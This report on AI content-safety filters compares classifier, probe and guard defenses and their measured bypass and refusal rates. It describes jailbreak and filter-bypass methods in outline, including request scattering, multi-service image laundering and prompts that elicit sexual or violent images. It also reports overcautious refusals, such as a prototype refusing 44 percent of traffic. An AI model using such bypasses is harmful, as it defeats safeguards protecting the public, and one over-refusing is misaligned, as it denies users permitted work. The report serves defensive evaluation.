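$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\, p_{T'})$$

Here $y$ is the label of the complete answer, $p_{T'}$ is the predicted probability of harm after $T'$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalizes predictions that differ from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

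When the classifier is in use, a single high score permanently stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it by gradually replacing each prediction with the highest one so far. Scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so training fully penalizes an early false alarm even when later scores fall. The change was gradual because training this way from the start can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token gets corrected.

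For the red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, Anthropic invited 405 participants through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The best report contained fully detailed answers to five. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the better results came from exploiting the automated grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

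This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version that covers only chemical weapons. They expanded the list of permitted topics, switched to a smaller model for the classifiers and reset the thresholds. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the new thresholds could raise the refusal rate in multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

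The researchers tested the new version with automated jailbreaks, including attack types they had left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

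The favorable figures come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused far too often, while the practical version was tested only against automated attacks. Broader coverage also increases wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons topics, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic.

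### Checking the whole exchange at lower cost

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and responses separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking material, which got it past the prompt classifier. They also made the model answer in language that seemed harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such tricks often make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

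The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps evaluating the answer in light of that prompt. They compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run because a larger model processed every answer.

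A cascade reduced the compute required. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, screens all traffic and passes roughly 10 percent of it to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the main one makes the final decision. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient main classifier.

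### A probe on the model's own activations

Even a small external classifier has to process the text from scratch, although the protected model has already done so. A linear probe reuses that work. At each token $t$, it multiplies the model's activations $\psi_t$ by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score $z_t$ into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

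A simple probe overreacts to single words, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 10. The token scoring 10 would by itself give a 99.995 percent probability of harm, but the average is −2.2, which gives about 10 percent. In use, the service keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

The labels cause another problem, because they apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer often starts harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that opening. The researchers therefore give each position in the training loss a weight that depends on its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

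$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$, fixed at 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. For a harmful exchange with averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the loss with equal weights is 1.73, almost all of it from the harmless opening. With the new weights it is 0.03, because the last position has 99.7 percent of the weight, so the probe doesn't need to score the opening as harmful. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the loss would rise from 1.40 with equal weights to 4.0. Training therefore penalizes false alarms heavily, which is appropriate when one alarm ends the answer.

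Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with the main external classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Because the attacks were recorded earlier, nobody had tuned them to fool the probe.

The production system combines a probe with an external classifier. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent to the classifier. Those exchanges get a final score of $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44 percent probability of harm. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two make different errors.

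### Four versions compared

The table summarizes the four systems. Compute use is relative to the older two-classifier design, and the refusal rate is the share of real queries that each system would refuse.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073 |
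| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the older design added about 23.7 percent more compute, as in the 2025 study, the production system adds less than 1 percent.

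The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on very few discoveries. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If discoveries are independent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none even if the newer design were no more robust. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds. They argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness.

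Refusal rates didn't fall steadily either. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05 percent from a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, and compare it with the 0.38 percent of the 2025 study. But the rate was only 0.073 percent for their own version of the older design, and 0.036 percent for the cascade without a probe.

Participants in the bounty program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants found none for the cascade either, but experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. All four systems also cover only weapons of mass destruction, where few users have a legitimate need for the prohibited details. A policy on gore or harassment has many more borderline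 cases.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks companies' safeguards with their cooperation. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined, though the effort required had grown. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

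Protection depends heavily on the subject. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build their extra monitors for one kind of misuse, and those monitors don't catch other content the policy prohibits.

Attacks have also become more automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, its team needed about six hours to get past the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request tested, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated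 its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

These times measure the whole service, including the model's own refusals, not just the classifiers. They probably also understate the work an outsider would face. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, access to its monitors' reasoning and the option to have some protections switched off. But once one attacker finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can reuse it without repeating that work until the company blocks it.

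## How well do filters catch prohibited images in public services?

By OpenAI's own count, its filters let through about 1 percent of deliberate attempts to get a prohibited picture. Outside testers have still obtained gory, sexual and deceptive images from its service and from competitors. Some of these images got through because the filter failed to enforce a rule, and others because the company's policy didn't prohibit them.

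### From fixed concepts to a written policy

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 measures resemblance. It uses CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, to turn the finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers $e$ that represents its content. The checker also stores embeddings of 17 prohibited concepts, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each with its own threshold $\theta_i$. It blocks the picture if the cosine similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold:

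$$\frac{e \cdot c_i}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert} > \theta_i$$

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the checker stored a concept as (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.7. The checker would pass a picture at (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, and withhold one at (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.8.

This check is fast, and because it never receives the prompt, a misleading request can't change how it classifies an image. But it detects only the concepts on its list. Rando and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the list covered sexual content but not violence or gore. Adding "wounds" wouldn't have solved the history teacher's problem, because a 1916 field hospital may match that concept as closely as a horror film scene does.

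OpenAI's main image filter is now a multimodal model, which takes both images and text. OpenAI trained it to reason about the content policy and the intent behind the prompt. Like a language model trained on a written policy, it can allow for exceptions but can also misjudge the context.

OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a failure, from an image that matches a category of prohibited content to one that poses a real risk of harm. This probably keeps some harmless pictures from being blocked, but it makes the company's safety figures depend more on its own view of what is harmful.

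### Three chances to stop a picture

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI documented in September 2026, a language model checks the request before the image generator receives it. A multimodal filter then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and can stop generation. It also examines the finished picture before the user gets it.

An uploaded picture and a prompt can each be harmless but together produce a prohibited edit. A photo of a colleague in office clothes breaks no rule, and neither does a request for a picture of someone in underwear, but combining them could produce a sexual image of a real person without their consent. OpenAI's safeguards for Images 2.5 therefore include a check that analyzes the prompt and the uploaded picture together.

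Image filters also have to check the text in images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes asking the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough to help. In response, OpenAI filtered every picture entering or leaving the system under a version of its biological safety policy. It reports that the filter performed about as well on 772 images of this kind as the corresponding filters do on text.

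For Images 2.5, OpenAI went further and had the image models write their reasoning and answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture. An image service that can draw a page of instructions has much the same enforcement problem as a chatbot. Neither of the two models behind the product reached the level OpenAI classifies as high capability, but the company kept the biological safeguards.

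OpenAI also reviews activity afterward and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse. This can limit further attempts, but users keep the pictures they already have.

### What each check caught

The April test of Images 2.0 is unusually informative because OpenAI measured the prompt check and the output check separately. It generated images from 3,112 adversarial prompts and had a model judge each image ten times. It then recorded which checks would have caught the images that the model judged to be violations.

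OpenAI ran the same prompts in the product's thinking mode, in which a model reasons about the request before the picture is made. OpenAI repeated many of the prompts because the first run produced too few violations to measure the checks accurately.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the output check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
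| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the output check was stronger than the prompt check, but it missed 87 violations. The prompt check caught 60 of those, more than two thirds.

In thinking mode, the filters missed one violation in eight instead of one in 25, but undetected violations made up almost the same share of all images. OpenAI trained thinking mode with safe completions, the method it also uses for text, so the model often responds to a prohibited request with a harmless picture. This probably removes the most obvious violations and leaves the filters with fewer but harder cases. A filter's detection rate therefore depends partly on the model it is used with, and can fall even if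 the filter hasn't gotten worse.

### The results for Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports one of three outcomes for each adversarial prompt: the system produced a safe image, the safeguards blocked the result, or the user would have seen a violation. The table gives the figures for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what proportion of the prompts without a safe image the safeguards blocked.

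| Category | Safe image (%) | Blocked (%) | Violation shown (%) | Stopped, if not safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
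| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 94 |

OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked when its safeguards withheld a picture, so the 95 percent in the first row isn't the output check's own detection rate. It may include requests that the prompt check stopped before any picture existed, some of which might have led to a safe image. The April test is better evidence about the output check because it examined the finished pictures.

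The safeguards are clearly weakest on wrongdoing. The percentages for this category are consistent with the safeguards blocking 25 of 245 prompts and letting 7 violations through. These pictures may be hard to recognize because the harm often lies in how they are used. A forged receipt, for example, is meant to look like an ordinary receipt, whereas nudity is usually visible in the picture.

The perfect score for extremism is limited evidence because the test appears to have used only 39 prompts, judging by the reported percentages. If the true rate of violations were 7 percent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 39 prompts.

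The overall figure also depends on an automated judge, and OpenAI acknowledges that the judge's labels may contain errors. Most of the results were images that the judge labeled safe, so if it had missed a violation in just 1 percent of those images, the share of prompts that led to a visible violation would rise from 1.09 to about 1.9 percent.

OpenAI's figures from different months aren't directly comparable. Images 2.0 showed violations for 0.87 percent of generated images in the April test but for 1.64 percent of prompts in the September test. The September test may have been harder, or OpenAI may have changed how it counted. Images 2.5 had a lower rate in the September test, 1.09 percent, but the difference from Images 2.0 wasn't statistically significant. The test does establish a smaller improvement, since Images 2.5 more often produced a safe image in the first place.

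The prompts were also a fixed set, so the figures don't cover adaptive attacks. Ordinary users would cause violations far less often than these prompts did. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so these figures describe an earlier version of the product.

### Blocking a picture or drawing a different one

OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89 percent of the adversarial prompts about sexual content, but 90 percent of the political ones produced a safe image. The most likely explanation is that a political request usually still makes sense after the model changes the prohibited part. If someone asks for a photo of ballots being burned, the model can draw a cartoon or an ordinary polling station instead. A request for pornography has nothing left to draw once the prohibited part is removed, so the service has to refuse it or block the image after generating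 it.

The figures suggest that changing the output and blocking it suit different parts of a policy, but they don't prove it. OpenAI may simply send sexual requests through a stricter prompt check, or it may have written political test prompts that were easier to turn into something harmless.

*A Safety Report* found a similar contrast between two commercial models on a benchmark called T2ISafety. Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a risky request to make the picture milder, and 52 percent of its images were safe. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies more on blocking, and 40 percent of its images were safe. Requests that got past Seedream's filters often produced highly toxic images, a predictable drawback of filtering, since a filter doesn't make the picture milder. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the two approaches, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

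Altering a requested picture instead of refusing can also give weaker protection than it seems to. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a test in which testers asked the image service Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave that picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back. Judged on Runway's output alone, the picture would have counted as safe. Ahmed reasonably concludes that refusing outright is sometimes better.

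### Fake election images

The Runway case comes from a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. Between February and August 2026, its researchers tested how popular AI tools handle false claims about elections. Six chatbots consistently declined to endorse the claims in text, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. Every tool tested on images produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

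The contrast suggests that a company's safeguards for text don't necessarily work for images. A chatbot can correct a false claim in its answer, but a realistic image of the same claim has no obvious place for a correction.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the American midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of six companies, OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

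In the spring test, two versions of ChatGPT had also responded differently to requests for a fake Homeland Security memo. The slower version refused to make one without a watermark identifying it as fictional, while the faster version removed the watermark on request. By October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew a cartoon of it. The company had evidently been able to enforce the rule all along but hadn't done so consistently.

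Two other services had become more permissive. Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but now produced one, with some garbled text. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's images had become more realistic and still carried an invisible watermark. An invisible watermark can help a platform trace a picture, but people who see the picture get no warning from it.

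Other services don't reliably catch what the first one missed. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fake images were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

OpenAI's improvement in the Brennan Center test is hard to reconcile with another result from the same month. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. OpenAI itself reports a figure of 0.35 percent for political violations in Images 2.5.

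Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. OpenAI counts only images that violate its policy, while NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counts images that support a claim it has found to be false. The requests also differed. In the Brennan Center's retest, prompts about election fraud produced cartoons, whereas NewsGuard asked about candidates. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards for election fraud but not for candidates.

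A comparison with 2024 supports the same conclusion. NewsGuard tested three image generators that year with 20 prompts based on false news stories. xAI's Grok produced a misleading image for 16 of the prompts, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2. At the time, OpenAI blocked all pictures of candidates. It rejected more than 250,000 requests for them in the month before the 2024 presidential election (Greene et al., 2025).

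A ban on depicting candidates is easy to enforce because the prompt usually contains a name. But in March 2025, OpenAI ended its general block on pictures of adult public figures. A filter then has to determine whether a picture of a real politician is deceptive, which may depend on facts outside the prompt and the image. The rise from 10 to 80 percent may therefore be due more to a narrower rule than to a worse filter, though the two tests also used different prompts.

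A written rule doesn't guarantee enforcement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) obtained election disinformation from Midjourney in 65 percent of its test runs, even though Midjourney's guidelines prohibited images meant to influence an election. Grok may have had no rule for a filter to enforce. In the Brennan Center's test, it replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", but a chatbot's description of its own policy isn't reliable evidence of what the policy contains.

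### Innocent prompts with violent results

Several cases from 2026 involve content that OpenAI clearly prohibits. In January, the British security company Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT generate sexualized pictures of fictional and real people. According to its report, *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard informed OpenAI on January 28 and published the finding on February 19.

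In June, the BBC reported Mindgard's finding that small changes to a widely known prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexualized scenes that the prompt didn't ask for. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), some pictures showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. OpenAI's rules prohibit excessive violence except in certain educational, historical, artistic and news contexts.

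The prompt in such a case contains little evidence of a violation, so the output check has to stop the picture. In OpenAI's April test, the output check alone missed 12.7 percent of violations in standard mode, while both checks together missed 3.9 percent. An attack that always gets past the prompt check would roughly triple the share of violations that reach the user, even if the output check worked as well as usual. Mindgard's pictures may have been harder to classify than those in OpenAI's test, for example because they looked like artistic violence.

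Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May. Malwarebytes writes that OpenAI apparently hadn't answered by the time Mindgard published its findings, but did respond to the BBC. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI then added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard's researchers say they soon found other ways to get similar pictures.

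The problem affects multiple companies and model versions. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) described a technique that got nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models with some consistency.

None of these accounts gives a success rate, so they don't contradict OpenAI's figure of 0.52 percent for sexual content. They show that determined people could get past the filters, and the second Mindgard case suggests that closing one gap left others open. Filters can have a low average failure rate even if a few prompts get past them nearly every time. Once such a prompt circulates, the average over a fixed test set is a poor guide to how many prohibited images the service will produce.

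### Pictures that need consent

Filters can also fail when the finished picture looks acceptable and is harmful only because of its origin. In December 2025, WIRED found that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that the women often hadn't consented. In one Reddit thread, users traded prompts for getting Gemini to make such edits.

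A filter that checks only the generated image can't reliably tell whether a picture of a woman in a bikini is a holiday photo, an advertisement or a fake that humiliates a real person, because the three may look the same. Comparing the image with the uploaded photo shows that the service removed clothing, but not whether the person in the photo agreed. A company can avoid judging consent by prohibiting all edits that undress real people, but this also blocks some edits that people want of themselves.

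Services can also remove clothing without being asked. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two removed the hijab and drew hair in its place, and the other three gave inconsistent results. The services offered no option to keep the hijab. An ordinary nudity filter would pass these portraits because nothing in them is sexual. To catch the change, a service would need a rule about religious dress and a check that compares the picture before and after the edit.

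The largest public case involved Grok, which can reply to posts on the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, X users had it undress people in photos that others had shared. Most mainstream chatbots don't normally allow explicit images, but WIRED, quoted in Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, called Grok a notable exception.

Regulators reacted within weeks. On January 12, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, citing reports that people had used Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualized images of children. On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread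 of manipulated sexual images.

Grok's failure was partly one of enforcement, since xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children. But a policy that allows adult sexual content and bans it only for real people is harder to enforce than a ban on all explicit images, because the filter has to determine whether the person is real instead of only recognizing nudity. The ban on pornographic depictions also may not have covered bikini pictures.

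The European Union has since banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that entered into force that July.

Companies have also started to build separate filters for the most serious content. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material. This material is prohibited regardless of consent or other circumstances, so the criterion for classifying it is much clearer than for a picture of an adult in a bikini.

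## Which method is bypassed least under the same test?

No published test compares all the methods under the same conditions. In the closest comparisons for text, separate guard models stopped more attacks than statistical filters did, and usually more than added safety instructions. Results for constrained decoding differ too much between studies to rank it. For images, controlled tests have compared guidance with concept erasure, and different strictness settings of one output filter, but not steering with filtering.

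### Why published rates don't form a ranking

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety. It found that organizations use different test procedures, assumptions about the attacker, numbers of attempts and judges, so it avoided comparing figures from different papers when the procedures measured different things.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a bypass rate. If the attempts are independent, a 1 percent chance of bypass per attempt becomes about 10 percent over 10 attempts, 63 percent over 100 and 98 percent over 392.

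Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a paper that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack on Llama-2-13B and 31 percent for a rival. The paper drew 392 answers per request for its own attack and kept the one that scored as most harmful, but drew only one answer per request for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for its best jailbreak on that model, though with a different judge.

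This arithmetic is only a guide, because some requests succeed more easily than others. Luo and Han measured this in *CASCADE* by sending 100 plain harmful requests to several models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 46 | 16 | 7 |
| 15 | 83 | 56 | 22 | 7 |
| 36 | 94 | 63 | 26 | 8 |
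| 80 | 98 | 67 | 27 | 11 |

If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, Llama 3's 16 percent after 5 attempts would have grown to about 94 percent after 80. It reached only 27 percent, so most of these requests probably had almost no chance, however often the researchers repeated them.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. The usual rule requires only one success. With five independent attempts that each have a 50 percent chance of success, a request has a 97 percent chance of counting as broken under the usual rule and a 3 percent chance under this one.

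Judges add another source of error. If a judge flags a share $\text{TPR}$ of the real violations and a share $\text{FPR}$ of the acceptable answers, a system with a true rate $\alpha$ will on average show a rate of

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true violation rate of 50 percent and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The judge flags 90 percent of violations and 30 percent of acceptable answers from the first system, which gives a measured rate of 60 percent. It flags 76 percent of violations and 16 percent of acceptable answers from the second, which gives a measured rate of 46 percent. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

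*MultiBreak* (2026) found that switching the judge from Qwen3Guard to gpt-oss-safeguard changed the attack success rate by about 30 percent on the same outputs from two small models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the judges' accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. A defense that changes how a model writes can therefore change the model's measured attack success rate without changing how safe the model is.

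The test requests might not be prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about politics from a published benchmark. Answering one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline.

Studies also differ in what they allow attackers to do. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can't supply the start of an answer. This assumption is reasonable for many chat services, but it excludes the attack that SafeDecoding failed to stop in earlier tests.

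### Guards and instructions compared stage by stage

Luo and Han's study removes several of these differences. Every attack uses the same 100 prohibited requests and the same judge, and attacks of a similar kind get the same number of attempts, between 5 and 80. An attack counts as successful on a request if any attempt succeeds.

The researchers ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones of different kinds. They then tested the defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that the attacks usually defeat, so there is room to measure an improvement. The table gives the average relative reduction in attack success, so a reduction of 70 percent would lower a 90 percent success rate to 27 percent. Quality is the change in the AlpacaEval score on ordinary requests, averaged over Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

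| Stage | Defense | Reduction in attack success (%) | Change in quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | WildGuard | 79.9 | −9.6 |
| Prompt check | OSS, a 20-billion-parameter guard | 70.1 | −6.7 |
| Prompt check | Prompt Guard | 54.0 | −0.8 |
| Prompt check | Perplexity filter | 19.2 | −8.9 |
| Changed prompt | Self-Reminder | 18.1 | −6.7 |
| Changed prompt | ICD | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Changed prompt | RPO | 2.2 | −16.3 |
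| Changed prompt | DPP | 2.1 | −7.1 |
| Output check | WildGuard | 70.8 | −6.8 |
| Output check | GuardReasoner | 67.2 | −8.3 |
| Output check | Llama Guard | 67.0 | −4.1 |
| Output check | XGuard | 15.8 | −7.4 |

The perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, such as strings of random characters. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, ICD adds examples of safe behavior, and RPO and DPP add text optimized for safety.

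WildGuard provides the clearest evidence about timing because Luo and Han used it in both positions. It stopped more attacks when it checked the prompt, but reduced quality less when it checked the prompt and answer together. Results from one guard on two old models can't establish a general rule, and the choice of guard clearly matters more than its position. XGuard reduced attack success by only 15.8 percent in the same position where WildGuard reduced it by 70.8 percent.

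Counting an attack as successful if any of up to 80 attempts works also makes defenses look weaker than they would in a single try. Suppose a guard cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10 to 1 percent. Over 80 independent attempts, the success rate falls only from nearly 100 to 55 percent, so a guard that stops nine in ten otherwise successful attempts appears to reduce success by only 45 percent.

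Combinations did better. Four prompt guards together cut attack success by 95.4 percent, and four output guards cut it by 87.6 percent. The best pair of prompt changes reduced it by only 30.5 percent. Luo and Han recommend three setups, which they also tested on two newer small models using 200 requests, most of them not in the first test. The last two columns give the reduction for those models.

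| Setup | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 (%) | Change in quality (%) | Added time (s) | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards, Self-Reminder, three output guards | 97.4 | −9.2 | 2.16 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Two prompt guards, two output guards | 94.6 | −7.8 | 0.48 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7 | −9.6 | −0.02 | 90.4 | 84.8 |

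On the newer models, the two larger setups rejected 7 to 8 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and the smallest rejected 1.2 percent. Neither model rejected any without these defenses.

The study leaves out refusal training and constrained decoding. Luo and Han also chose the attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, so the results may overstate how well some guards would resist a different attack.

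### Sixteen defenses on one Llama model

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes constrained decoding in its comparison. The researchers ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with the same 50 harmful requests. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also measured over-refusal and response time on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

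| Defense | Where it acts | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 0.0 | 100.0 | 14.2 |
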